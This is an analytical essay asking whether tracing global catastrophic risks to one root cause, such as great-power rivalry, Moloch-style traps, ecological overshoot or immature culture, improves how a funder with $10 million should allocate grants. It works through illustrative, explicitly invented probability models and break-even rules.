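# Whether single-root-cause accounts of global catastrophic risk help or hurt prioritization

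## What the disagreement is about

Global catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that does serious harm to humanity across the world. The usual human-made examples are nuclear war, engineered pandemics, dangerous AI and ecological collapse, and the people who work on them disagree about how to divide their effort. Some use risk-by-risk analysis, in which they estimate each risk separately, rank the risks, and split money and labour among them. Others take a single-root-cause view, which holds that most or all of these dangers come from one underlying cause, such as competition that nobody can safely leave or a culture too immature for its technology, and that effort should go first to addressing that cause.

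For a funder with $10 million to spend, the dispute is about which grants to make. The money could pay for pandemic detection, such as laboratories that look for new viruses in sewage, or for AI safety research. Or it could pay for talks between American and Chinese officials, on the theory that rivalry between the two countries is the root cause of both dangers, because each side takes risks in biology and AI for fear of falling behind.

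Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, faces this choice in practice. It supports work on biosecurity and AI, and it also funds "backchannel" diplomacy, meaning unofficial talks among current, former and likely future officials of rival powers. It estimates that philanthropy gives only $1 million to $4 million a year to such programmes involving the United States. When it launched its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, Founders Pledge gave special emphasis to international stability because it believes that stability affects several of the biggest risks at once. That is close to the single-root-cause view, though Founders Pledge does not rely on it entirely, since it also funds biosecurity.

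### Risks, causes and a blown fuse

In 2022 the US Congress ordered a federal assessment of global catastrophic risk. The U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* now defines the term as the risk of events serious enough to harm or set back human civilisation globally. Its examples include pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes, abrupt climate change and emerging technologies. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), at the research organisation RAND, wrote the assessment. It is a clear case of risk-by-risk analysis because it examines the likelihood, consequences and causes of six threats separately.

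Existential risk is a narrower idea. In the American statute, it means the possibility of human extinction. Philosophers usually also include the chance of a permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. *What is existential security?* (MichaelA, 2020) explains that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord includes a collapse or a dystopia from which humanity never recovers, as well as extinction. A war that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe on any definition, but it would be an existential one only if the survivors never rebuilt.

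Engineers at NASA found that the agency's guidelines and training courses defined "root cause" in several ways, so NASA's *Root Cause Analysis* (2003) set out one vocabulary. In its example, a fuse blows and the lights go out. A technician can replace the fuse, or trace the short circuit behind it and repair the wire. But the wire shorted because nobody maintained it, and nobody maintained it because the maintenance budget was too small. The small budget is the root cause because it is the earliest cause in the chain whose removal would have prevented the outcome.

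The same building also has a water pump, which shares a damp basement with the wire. Damp corrodes both, so it is a common cause, one that makes several failures more likely at once. It is not the root cause of either failure, because without maintenance both might have failed in a dry basement too. The building's guard works the night shift alone. This doesn't start any faults, but it makes any fault more likely to end in disaster because she has no one to help her. Her working alone represents a risk factor, which in this field means a condition that raises the chance of existential catastrophe through other risks. War between great powers is the standard example. Finally, if the lights fail and someone lights a candle that sets fire to a curtain, one failure has triggered another, which is a cascade. A battery lamp would have prevented the fire without any change to the wire, the damp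 or the budget.

NASA's method also focuses less on root causes than its name suggests. NASA expects most failures to have several root causes. Its investigators keep asking "why" until they reach organisational factors, run out of data, or arrive at a problem that neither NASA nor its contractors can correct, so where a causal chain ends depends partly on who is tracing it and what they can change. NASA calls for action on immediate causes, such as the blown fuse, as well as underlying ones, such as the budget. When funds are short, it suggests calculating how much each cause contributes to the outcome.

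### Three claims under one name

Someone who says that the great risks share a root cause may be making any of these claims:

1. *Explanatory:* the risks share an upstream cause.
2. *Counterfactual:* weakening that cause would lower all of them.
3. *Practical:* the next unit of effort does more good there than anywhere else.

Only the practical claim tells the funder which grant to make, and it does not follow from the other two.

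Explaining a danger is different from reducing it, because removing a cause may not remove the danger. The effects of a cause can outlast it. Rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union led both to build enormous nuclear arsenals, and thousands of warheads remained after the Soviet Union collapsed. Another cause may also be enough to produce the same danger. In *The root cause*, a fictional dialogue on a web forum for effective altruism (a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good), an AI safety researcher called Diego complains that OpenAI races because of its investors, its commercial competitors and China. If Washington and Beijing made peace, OpenAI would still face pressure from its investors and competitors.

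The gap between the counterfactual claim and the practical claim is wider. Diego's manager, Amina, illustrates it by asking whether a doctor treating a heart attack would prescribe a low-fat diet or use a defibrillator. Diet may well have caused the heart attack, and a better diet, started decades earlier, might have prevented it along with other illnesses. But changing the diet won't help in the next ten minutes, so the practical claim is false here even though the explanatory claim is true.

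Diego does not dispute the medicine, but he answers that advanced AI may take longer to arrive than Amina expects, that culture can change faster than she thinks, and that technology can speed the change. These replies concern time and what effort can achieve. By that point he and Amina are no longer arguing about causes, and I suspect many real arguments about root causes would also move away from causes if the parties separated the claims early.

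Diego's better argument is that direct work deals with one danger at a time while new technologies keep bringing new ones, so even a long run of successes ends in a loss. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, report Ord's estimate that total existential risk this century is about one in six. If the risk stayed at that level, humanity's chance of surviving ten centuries would be about 16%, so the risk has to be brought down and kept down. Whether work on a root cause would do that is a separate question. One reader of the dialogue doubted it, because a single remedy for five problems seems less likely to exist than several specialised ones.

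Funders mix the claims too. Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) says that every potentially catastrophic challenge requires international cooperation, and that tension between the United States and China threatens humanity's ability to prepare. If all of this is true, the counterfactual claim looks plausible. The charity also judges that backchannel diplomacy is among the most underfunded and highest-leverage areas. This is a practical claim, and supporting it requires evidence about what such talks achieve per dollar.

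### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many funders compare problems by three factors: how much is at stake (importance), how far more effort would help (tractability) and how little effort there is now (neglectedness). 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, from a non-profit that advises people on their careers, defines them so that they multiply:

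good done per extra dollar = (good done by solving the whole problem) × (share of the problem solved by doubling the effort) × (proportional increase in effort from one extra dollar)

Some invented figures show how this works for the funder. Importance here means the percentage-point drop in total existential risk if the problem vanished, and each dollar within the first doubling of effort is assumed to be equally useful.

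| | Pandemic detection | Work on rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed by solving the whole problem | 3 points | 6 points |
| Current yearly spending | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Increase from an extra $10 million | 1% | 10% |
| Share solved by doubling the effort | 10% | 0.5% |
| Risk removed by the extra $10 million | 0.003 points | 0.003 points |

The two grants tie in this example because rivalry is twice as important and ten times as neglected, but doubling the work on it would solve a twentieth as large a share of the problem. If doubling that work would solve 1% of the problem, the funder should pay for the talks. At 0.1%, detection is the better grant by a factor of five. The choice depends on this percentage, which nobody knows well.

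Ageing is a clear example of a shared cause. 80,000 Hours attributes almost two thirds of the world's ill health to it in some way, yet only a tiny number of institutes try to prevent the causes of ageing rather than treat cancer, stroke and other diseases that result from it. Many scientists think ageing is very hard to solve, which counts heavily against working on it now, though 80,000 Hours says its scale and neglect might make up for this.

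The method's results depend on where the analyst draws the edge of the problem, a weakness that matters a good deal for root causes. Narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones. Malaria, for example, looks more pressing than "global health" because it is an especially promising part of global health. Anyone with a motive can also improve a problem's score by redefining it. 80,000 Hours therefore insists on measuring importance and neglectedness for the same problem. Suppose an analyst credited backchannel talks with addressing all the risk from rivalry, but counted only the few million dollars that philanthropists spend on the talks. That would break the rule, because foreign ministries also work on rivalry.

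Diego scores his root cause, the immaturity of modern culture, at ten out of ten for scale and nine for neglectedness, arguing that hardly anyone works on it explicitly. But teachers, clergy, novelists and politicians have long tried to change the culture. 80,000 Hours would leave such indirect effort out of the neglectedness score and lower the tractability score instead, since other people will already have tried many of the promising approaches. Diego gives tractability two out of ten. That lowers the overall rating more than it seems to, because the factors multiply and every two points on the 80,000 Hours scale stand for a factor of ten.

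### What counts as helping

A single-root-cause framing helps prioritization if the people who adopt it choose an allocation that lowers total risk more than the one they would otherwise have chosen. It hurts if their allocation lowers total risk less, and it has no effect if they make the same grants as before.

This test does not depend on whether the framing is true, because an accurate account of causes can draw money towards a problem that grants cannot change, while a crude one can lead a funder to a good programme that specialists in pandemics or AI had overlooked. The three factors are only an aid to the test. *Evaluation Frameworks* describes them as proxies for the true marginal impact of an investment and says that only this impact matters in the end.

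Total risk is the right measure because causes overlap. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord measures both risks and risk factors by how much total existential risk would fall if they were gone. This puts an asteroid and a war on the same scale. But these reductions do not add up to the total, because removing one factor can reduce the benefit of removing another, so a funder who added them up would count some of the benefit twice.

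Ord also expects the idea of risk factors to both help and hurt prioritization. He worries that without it, people who care about existential risk stay within their own specialties and dismiss a colleague who works on peace between great powers. But the idea may also lead them to drift into generic good works that everyone already supports, such as better education, and lose the advantage of a neglected and specific target. A very large factor can still be a poor target if almost everything affects it, because any one contribution to it will be very small.

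The test concerns the next unit of effort, so it does not require an all-or-nothing answer. Returns usually diminish with more funding, so once someone has made this year's best grant, a different grant may be better. Diego ends by asking only that some people work on the root cause while others continue AI safety work.

### Evidence that bears on the test

Nobody can test both allocations on the same world, so the evidence has to come from models and neighbouring fields. Probability models can show when a shared cause should change how money is allocated and how strong that cause would have to be, but the modeller supplies the numbers. Engineers have counted real failures for decades and can estimate how often one cause defeats several safeguards at once, but they work from a complete list of a machine's parts, and no such list exists for the world. In medicine, controlled trials can compare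 treating a shared cause with treating a single disease.

Research on interacting risks is more relevant. It can trace how one crisis contributes to another, but knowing that a link exists doesn't tell us how much spending on it would achieve. People have tried both specific and general remedies in the past, but the cases are few and lack control groups.

The rest of the evidence is about the people who set priorities. Experiments on judgement can show how choices change when someone considers many risks together instead of one at a time. Published rankings and budgets show whether a change of framing shifted any funding, and to which risks.

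## What has been proposed as the single cause

Writers who trace the great risks to a single root cause variously blame competition, an economy that is using up the natural world, weak government, domination by elites, or an immature culture. The funder with $10 million would make a different grant for each of these causes.

The best known of these writers is Daniel Schmachtenberger, whose video interviews have drawn hundreds of thousands of views. He calls the shared cause of today's catastrophic risks the metacrisis, and his account draws partly on older ideas. *Metacrisis*, an online overview, traces one of them to "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander.

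### Competition that nobody can leave

Alexander describes the multipolar trap, in which competitors each act in their own interest, all end up worse off, and none can safely stop alone. In his account, everyone wants more of one thing, such as profit or military strength, and one competitor finds a way to get more of it by giving up something else. That competitor pulls ahead, so the others must make the same sacrifice or lose. Once they all have, nobody is ahead and the thing they gave up is gone, and the process repeats when someone finds something else to give up.

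Arms races are one of the 14 examples in Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch". Most countries would rather spend less on weapons and more on hospitals, but a country that disarms alone risks invasion by a neighbour that hasn't. Alexander uses Moloch, an ancient god, as a metaphor for whatever keeps people in such traps. He argues that a whole society can keep doing something that none of its members want.

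Alexander also gives four reasons why people have anything left to sacrifice. Resources are sometimes so plentiful that competitors can waste some. Physical limits help, since a worker who never sleeps produces little. Competition can reward good behaviour, as when a coffee grower has to please customers. And people coordinate through laws, customs and governments. He fears that technology will weaken the first three. A robot needs no sleep, for example, and a company that employs only robots has no reason to offer decent wages.

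Schmachtenberger turned this idea into the first of two "generator functions", his term for processes that keep producing catastrophic risks. *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk*, a short statement on his website Civilization Emerging, opens with the claim that win-lose games "multiplied by exponential technology self terminate". In his view, people have always gained by making others lose, and this explains almost all the harm they have done. The harm stayed limited while their tools were weak, but it grows as technology multiplies in power. Since nobody can un-invent the technology, he concludes that the harm will eventually be large enough to end civilisation. He proposes finding "anti-rivalrous" games, in which people no longer gain at each other's expense.

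The argument also depends on rivalry growing more dangerous as weapons grow more powerful. This is often true, but rivals may also become more careful as war becomes more destructive.

### An economy that uses up what supports it

Schmachtenberger's other generator function rests on a distinction between complex systems, such as a forest that organises itself and usually grows back after a fire, and complicated ones, such as a power grid that engineers designed and that cannot repair itself. He argues that modern civilisation consumes complex systems to build complicated ones. It takes materials from one place and dumps waste in another, so resources run down, pollution builds up, and nature loses its ability to recover. The built systems also come to depend on one another, so a failure in one can spread to the rest. He thinks earlier, local civilisations failed in a related way, but the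 modern one is global.

Ecologists use the word overshoot when a population consumes resources faster than its environment can replace them. The best-known warning about human overshoot is *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report that blamed exponential growth in population and consumption. *Metacrisis* says the report's computer model has serious limitations, though some researchers argue that later data still fit it. Nate Hagens, who left Wall Street to study these questions, concentrates on energy. He argues that fossil fuels gave societies a temporary energy surplus, which they used to grow larger and more complex. They now depend on a flow of cheap energy that cannot last, and they have borrowed and planned on the assumption that growth will continue.

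Purdey (2025), in *The social pathology of polycrisis*, argues that people have an exaggerated sense of human exceptionalism, which leads them to think that natural limits do not apply to them. In this account, governments of every kind, capitalist and socialist, therefore commit themselves to endless growth, which breaches the planet's limits and ties economies together so tightly that local crises spread.

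Overshoot explains ecological collapse much better than it explains the other great risks. A laboratory could release an engineered virus even in a country living well within its ecological means. Civilization Emerging's *Critical Factors*, Schmachtenberger's outline of the risks, partly answers this objection by warning that ecological damage can lead to mass migration and then to violence, which might make people more willing to use terrible weapons. If so, overshoot is a risk factor for an engineered pandemic but not its root cause.

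### Too little control over dangerous inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is the most careful of these accounts, though Bostrom does not use the word "metacrisis". He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and humanity cannot put a ball back.

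Bostrom illustrates a black ball by imagining that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce, but physicists did not know that in advance. If bombs had been easy to make, many cities would probably have been destroyed, because in any large population a few people want to cause such destruction.

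His hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

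1. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
2. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
3. People and states have a wide range of motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sorts the possible black balls by how they would cause devastation.

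| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Extremely effective policing in every country |
| Powerful states have strong reasons to attack | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker almost unharmed | Strong global governance |
| Many people each do slight damage that adds up | Global warming of 15°C or 20°C | Global governance that makes every state do its part |
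| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that converts the planet into "strange matter" | Better luck, or more caution |

The table shows that even the semi-anarchic default condition combines separate gaps in policing and global governance. Closing one can widen the other. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing, conscripting and persuading their own people. Better domestic surveillance might therefore stop a lone bomber but make a great-power war more likely.

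Neither reform would prevent the hidden dangers in the last row. Bostrom defines these as cases in which even perfectly coordinated decision-makers would have gone ahead, because they had misjudged the technology. He gives a real example of such a misjudgement, the 1954 hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo. American scientists predicted a yield of about six megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. A similar mistake about a more dangerous technology could be fatal even in the best-governed world.

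### Domination and immature culture

Luke Kemp, a Cambridge researcher who studies how societies collapse, blames domination. In his account, small elites gained control of weapons and easily seized resources such as stored grain, and used them to extract wealth and labour from everyone else. This increased inequality, which made these societies fragile. Kemp thinks a few powerful states and companies now produce most of the world's catastrophic risk as they compete for dominance. He wants to spread power more widely, for example through citizens' assemblies, which is close to the opposite of creating a strong world authority.

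Other writers argue that the underlying cause is culture rather than institutions. In the dialogue between the AI safety researcher Diego and his manager Amina, Diego starts with a disaster in which a company releases dangerous AI because it is racing its competitors. Amina thinks the explanation stops there, since competition is just game theory and human nature. Diego replies that people keep such races going partly because they believe rivalry is natural. In his view, they also want advanced AI so badly because they assume that better technology is always good, and they trust markets to prevent any harm. He attributes these assumptions to modernity, the culture that has prevailed since the Enlightenment. He credits modernity with doubling life expectancy, but thinks it has given people the power to destroy themselves without the maturity to manage that power.

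Schmachtenberger traces his two generator functions to a similar underlying cause. He argues that science has given people a solid understanding of cause and effect, and so a great deal of power, but no equally solid understanding of how to choose, so they default to game theory and play to win.

Those who blame culture blame different parts of it. Zak Stein, a philosopher of education who worked closely with Schmachtenberger, points to how each generation passes its culture to the next. The theologian John Milbank and the political theorist Adrian Pabst blame liberal individualism and want a return to older ideas of virtue and community.

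### Why removing risks one at a time may not be enough

The best argument for looking for a root cause is that new risks will replace the ones we remove. Civilization Emerging accepts that "radical investment" may slow the risks one at a time, but calls them inevitable while the generator functions remain. Diego makes the same argument, comparing direct work to whack-a-mole.

The argument depends on how well the remedy for one danger protects against the next, and Bostrom gives reasons to think many remedies protect poorly. Restricting access to materials works for enriched uranium, but it would fail for glass and batteries. Secrecy fails when other scientists can make the same discovery, and punishment doesn't deter people who are willing to die. He still supports specific measures where they can help. For example, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order,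 so that laboratories wouldn't need their own machines.

Some specific remedies apply to more than one risk. Sewage testing could reveal a virus that nobody has designed yet, so a grant for pandemic detection may protect against many future dangers. Bostrom notes that a period of vulnerability can end if someone invents an affordable defence. He therefore recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, which a funder can do one risk at a time.

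"Inevitable" is also too strong because catastrophe may never happen if people reduce the danger fast enough and keep it low. Keeping it low is hard for root-cause work too, because rivalry can return after a peace agreement and a foolish generation can follow a wiser one, so whichever approach the funder chooses will need continued effort.

Diego also argues from history that all civilisations eventually destroy themselves, naming the Babylonians, Romans, Mongols and Ottomans. One reader objected that these were states and dynasties, and that rivals or rebels replaced them while most of their people lived on. Rome's fall may have led to a long economic decline, but the reader doubted that the others' falls did. Bostrom writes that no human civilisation appears to have been destroyed, as opposed to transformed, by its own inventions. So the argument that risks will keep returning is mainly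 a forecast about future technology, and history gives it little support.

### When the remedy becomes a danger

The other strong argument is that controlling one risk can create another. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what it might take to stop every individual from causing mass destruction. Everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI watches the recordings, and officers step in when they see something suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, which is less than 1% of world output.

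A world government with better means of social control would be very useful to a dictator. Bostrom warns that such means could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government might fall into the hands of people with a terrible ideology. With no rival country to show that life could be better, their rule might last forever. Existential risk includes permanent dystopia as well as extinction, so such a system could reduce the risk of extinction without reducing total existential risk.

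Schmachtenberger uses this danger to argue for deeper change. He borrows the term "attractor" from complexity science, where it means a state a system tends to settle into. One attractor is collapse caused by unchecked competition, and another is authoritarian control. He hopes for a "third attractor", a civilisation that can coordinate globally without authoritarian rule. Wilberg (2025), in *Metacrisis and AI governance*, argues that people working on AI governance focus on avoiding collapse and should pay equal attention to avoiding authoritarian control. He suggests building on digital democracy, which Taiwan has tried, and on AI advisers that could help the whole population make decisions.

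Wilberg's advice could change how a funder allocates money. A funder who considered only accidents might think a treaty giving one agency control over all advanced AI was excellent, but think much less of it after also considering tyranny. But the funder does not need a theory of root causes to see this, because risk-by-risk analysts can add permanent tyranny to their list and ask how each grant would affect it.

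The argument also applies most strongly to remedies that treat a shared cause. Bostrom thinks that leaving the semi-anarchic default condition would take universal surveillance and world government, whereas a stockpile of masks gives nobody much power over others. Alexander faces the same difficulty. He calls the opposite of a trap a garden, where a single gardener decides where everything goes, and he admits that the gardener might turn out to be Stalin. Bostrom declines to say whether the benefits of stronger control outweigh the dangers. Schmachtenberger's third attractor would avoid the choice, but so far it describes a good outcome without an agreed way to reach it.

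### Many roots fit equally well

So far, the advocates of these root causes mostly cite the same dangers and arrange the causes in a different order. Diego treats belief as more fundamental than competition. Schmachtenberger replies to views like this that an AI company with a wise culture would lose its market to a faster company, which suggests that incentives decide which beliefs survive. Purdey acknowledges that capitalism, industrial modernity and human nature are all plausible alternatives to his own explanation, but then treats capitalism as part of it. Arms races and climate change are consistent with all these accounts, so they aren't evidence for one over the others.

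Which account a funder accepts affects what it funds. If Bostrom is right, it might fund inspectors to enforce a treaty. Stein's account would favour education, Hagens's an economy that uses less energy, and Kemp's citizens' assemblies. Unlike NASA's investigators, writers on root causes have no common rule for where to stop asking "why", and they stop in different places.

Schmachtenberger's account has two roots, and either could exist without the other. Countries could exhaust their soil without going to war, or fight a nuclear war even if they recycled everything. He can answer that both roots come from having more power than wisdom. That may well be true, but it also applies to problems that aren't global catastrophic risks, such as drunk driving, and it doesn't help a funder decide where to begin. Civilization Emerging lists more roots, such as broken feedback loops and short-term incentives.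 It also says that "[Almost] all" the catastrophic risks share the same generator functions, so it allows for exceptions.

Some of the exceptions are natural risks, such as asteroids and volcanic eruptions, which rivalry doesn't cause. Civilization Emerging avoids this problem in its shorter statement by limiting the claim to risks that humans create. A defender could add that fragile technology makes natural disasters worse, since a solar storm does far more harm to a society that depends on electricity. This is a good reason to protect the grid, but a funder could pay for that without addressing rivalry. Accidents like those in the last row of Bostrom's table are a greater difficulty for accounts based on competition, because they are human-made and could happen without any rivalry.

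A reply to Alexander shows how easily another root cause can replace his. In this dialogue between two friends, Carl blames the world's troubles on Mot, a Canaanite god of death who represents missing technology. Carl sees Mot at work whenever someone suffers from an incurable disease. Allen objects that no single force is holding technology back. He says that lacking technology is humanity's normal condition and that science is simply hard.

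Carl agrees, and says the same is true of coordination. People had to invent ways of trusting strangers, just as they had to invent the steam engine, and he considers the limited liability company as important as the engine. Coordination also takes years of negotiation, and it needs safeguards against people who would hijack it, as fascists did. Carl would keep Moloch as a rallying cry, but not as an explanation for why the world is as it is. He thinks people who imagine a single enemy tend to look for a single way to defeat it.

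One reader defended Alexander by arguing that coordination comes first, because the way people coordinate determines which technologies they build. The reader also complained that Carl sometimes counts companies and constitutions as technology and sometimes doesn't. Both points are fair, but technology also determines what people need to coordinate about. In Bostrom's story about easy bombs, human nature and politics are the same as in real history, and only the physics is different. The Cold War is a real example. Many nuclear strategists believe the rivalry became more stable by the mid-1960s, once both superpowers had weapons that could survive a first strike, including missiles on submarines that were very hard to find. The rivalry continued, but each side had less to gain by attacking first.

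Moloch may also not be one thing. Wilberg went through Alexander's 14 examples and concluded that they have no common dynamic. He finds three, which are perverse incentives, races (such as arms races) and evolutionary selection. Members of Congress who please their own districts at the country's expense are responding to a perverse incentive. Alexander's story of an island of rats shows selection, because the rats that make art die out and those that spend all their time looking for food survive, though none of them planned it. A remedy for one dynamic may do nothing for another. New election rules could change what members of Congress want to do, but a country in an arms race needs some way of checking that its rival has disarmed too.

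Wilberg thinks some examples combine all three dynamics, and he still prefers to describe Moloch as a single system that contains them. This describes the AI industry reasonably well, since companies race one another, investors reward speed, and slower companies may not survive. But Wilberg says that AI governance researchers already know about all three dynamics, and that textbooks in the field cover them. A funder who supports these researchers may therefore not change any grants after learning that the dynamics belong to one system.

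### Whether immature culture is the root

One critic has also raised a more basic objection to Diego's argument. The critic accepted that technology is making people more powerful and that this has greatly increased their capacity to destroy themselves, but rejected Diego's next premise, that culture is too immature to manage the power. Diego defines culture as society's implicit assumptions, symbols, values and ways of making sense of the world, but he argues only that certain assumptions are dangerous. Values probably matter much more than symbols, and anyone trying to reduce the risk would need to know which parts of culture to change. The critic also doubted that the premise was true, since countries have cooperated when it mattered on nuclear proliferation, chemical weapons and ozone-depleting gases.

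The dialogue's author replied that the critic was relying on modern assumptions about what counts as knowledge. The author argued that people learn about the world from personal experience as well as careful studies, and that some harms of modern life are hard to measure. The author also warned that if a society pursues economic growth for long enough, growth may stop improving people's lives. The critic answered that most of this was not a counter-argument. The author's reply is a weak defence of the premise, because a person's experience of modern life may be good evidence that modern life is stressful, but it is little evidence of whether culture makes nuclear war or an engineered pandemic more likely.

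Jonathan Rowson, co-founder of Perspectiva, offers a better defence. He draws on Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that solved collective action problems. He argues that such problems have emotional and educational roots as well as economic ones, so cultural work could be a way out of multipolar traps. This answers Schmachtenberger's worry that a wise company will lose to its competitors, provided the new culture spreads to them too. Rowson is not very hopeful that it will. According to *Metacrisis*, he agrees with the writer Meg Wheatley that people cannot bring about change on the scale they keep calling for.

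In Bostrom's account, how much a change in people's values would achieve depends on the danger. He estimates that if a new technology let individuals commit mass murder, halving the number of people who would want to would reduce the risk by only about 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one attacker, ten or thousands to devastate civilisation. If the number is equally likely to fall anywhere across four tenfold steps, halving the number of attackers is a change of only about 0.3 of a step, which would prevent devastation in about 7.5% of cases. In the remaining cases, there would still be enough attackers, or there were too few to begin with.

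Improving people's values would also do little to prevent damage that many people cause together. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person who takes it a small share of their income, but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half the world. If people became altruistic enough that it took 2% instead of 1%, the change would prevent disaster only when the saving fell between those two figures.

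Changing attitudes is a more promising way to reduce risk when a few states hold the dangerous weapons. Bostrom says a nuclear standoff would be much less alarming if the two sides felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do. Changing the attitudes of a few governments is difficult, but much easier than changing almost everybody's. This favours the funder's grant for talks between American and Chinese officials over a broad campaign for a wiser culture, at least as a way of reducing the risk of war. It supports the talks much less as a remedy for every risk.

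Some defenders now accept that there are many roots. The philosopher Nicholas Hedlund finds causes of the metacrisis in psychology, culture, biology, and society and its environment. *Metacrisis* questions whether such a broad account still differs from a polycrisis, a set of causally entangled crises in several global systems that together do more harm than they would apart. Hedlund answers that his account includes people's inner lives, which the idea of a polycrisis usually leaves out. He may be right about the difference, but a funder who accepted his account would still have to choose among four kinds of cause by estimating what $10 million could change in each.

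## When a shared cause changes the best allocation

The case for spending $10 million on any root cause depends on the size of each risk, the share of that risk the cause accounts for, how much the money would weaken the cause, and how long the effect would last. Nobody knows these quantities well, but invented figures can show how large they would have to be to justify the spending.

### How risks combine

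Suppose an engineered pandemic and an AI disaster each have a 10% chance of destroying civilisation this century. If they are independent, the chance of escaping both is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%. If they always happen together, the total is only 10%, because both risks cover the same cases. If they can never both happen, the total is 20%.

It is unusual for one risk to rule out another, but Miller's *When two existential risks are better than one* models a case in which humanity might face unfriendly AI or the "great filter", but not both. The great filter is a supposed obstacle that stops nearly all civilisations before they spread through space. In this model, evidence for either danger counts against the other, so strong evidence for both may be better news than strong evidence for just one.

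Risks that share a cause usually fall somewhere between being independent and always occurring together. Suppose great-power rivalry has an even chance of being severe or mild this century, and each of two catastrophes has an 18% chance if it is severe and a 2% chance if it is mild. Each catastrophe then has a 10% chance overall. The chance of at least one is about 33% under severe rivalry and 4% under mild rivalry, which averages 18.4%. So even a strong shared cause leaves the total risk only slightly below the 19% for independent risks.

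The shared cause makes much more difference to what the funder can achieve. Guaranteeing mild rivalry would cut the total risk from 18.4% to 4%, whereas eliminating the AI risk would cut it to 10%. Rivalry is the better target in this example because it makes each catastrophe nine times as likely, and the correlation between them is only a by-product.

Correlation alone determines the best allocation in one extreme case, when the two catastrophes would always strike together. Eliminating one would then achieve nothing, because the other would still destroy civilisation, so only work on their shared cause would help.

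Funders need a link between risks that they can act on, but risks can also look correlated when there is no cause that anyone could remove. A badly handled epidemic might lead an analyst to raise her estimates for nuclear war and AI, because governments that handle one danger badly may handle others badly too. In an update to his book *The Precipice*, Ord distinguishes between making a risk smaller and discovering that it was always smaller. Cuts in emissions have made climate risk smaller, while evidence that the climate is less sensitive to emissions than scientists feared has only corrected their estimates.

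### Barriers that must all fail

Correlation lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe, but it raises the chance that every safeguard fails. Suppose an engineered virus must get past three barriers: a company that screens DNA orders, a laboratory's containment, and a hospital that isolates the first patients. Each barrier fails 10% of the time. If they fail independently, all three fail 0.1% of the time. If they always fail together, perhaps because one bankrupt government funds them all, all three fail 10% of the time, which is a hundred times as often. Engineers have measured this problem in real machines.

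*Compound existential risk* describes the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack on another airport had diverted extra planes there. The resulting congestion made it impossible to keep taxiing planes on a separate route from those taking off, so the attack contributed to the accident by removing a barrier that would normally have prevented a collision.

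An argument about a shared cause is stronger when the cause would disable many defences at once than when the argument relies on two disasters happening to coincide. People often worry that two disasters will strike in the same century and together finish humanity off. In his interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord points out that if each has a one in 100 chance, both will happen only one time in 10,000 unless something links them. He has found it hard to make such combinations a large part of total risk, though he would like others to put together the scariest case they can.

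Even then, addressing the shared cause may not be the best remedy. If the three barriers against the virus always fail together, halving the likelihood of whatever causes them to fail would reduce the risk from 10% to 5%. Adding a fourth barrier that also fails 10% of the time, but doesn't depend on the same government, would reduce it to 1%. The funder could pay for that barrier without fixing the government's finances.

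### A break-even rule

When risks are small, adding them together gives nearly the right total, and this makes it easy to compare upstream and direct work. Let *r* be the size of each risk and *f* the share of it due to the shared cause, meaning the share that would disappear if the cause did. Suppose $10 million of upstream work would cut the cause by a fraction *x*, while $10 million of direct work would cut the largest risk by a fraction *y*. Upstream work is the better grant when:

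*x* × (sum of *f* × *r* for all the risks) > *y* × (the largest *r*)

So the ratio *x*/*y* must exceed the largest risk divided by the total risk due to the cause. Three invented cases show how much this break-even point can vary.

| Size of the risks | Share due to the cause | Total risk due to the cause | Upstream work is better if *x*/*y* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 3% and 1% | Half of each | 7 points | 1.43 |
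| Five risks of 3% | Half of each | 7.5 points | 0.4 |
| 10%, 3% and 1% | A tenth of the largest, half of the others | 3 points | 3.3 |

If risks of 10%, 3% and 1% are each half due to rivalry, a grant that cuts the largest by 0.1% removes as much risk as talks that cut rivalry by 0.143%. With five such risks of 3% each, the talks would need to cut rivalry by only 0.04% to match a grant that cuts one risk by 0.1%. Rivalry accounts for about the same amount of danger in both cases, but direct work on one risk achieves less when the risks are equal, because even eliminating one completely would remove only 3 percentage points.

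Some disagreements about root causes may therefore be about whether one risk is much larger than the rest. Someone who thinks that AI poses most of the danger, and that rivalry explains little of the danger from AI, has a good reason to fund AI safety even if rivalry causes all the other risks.

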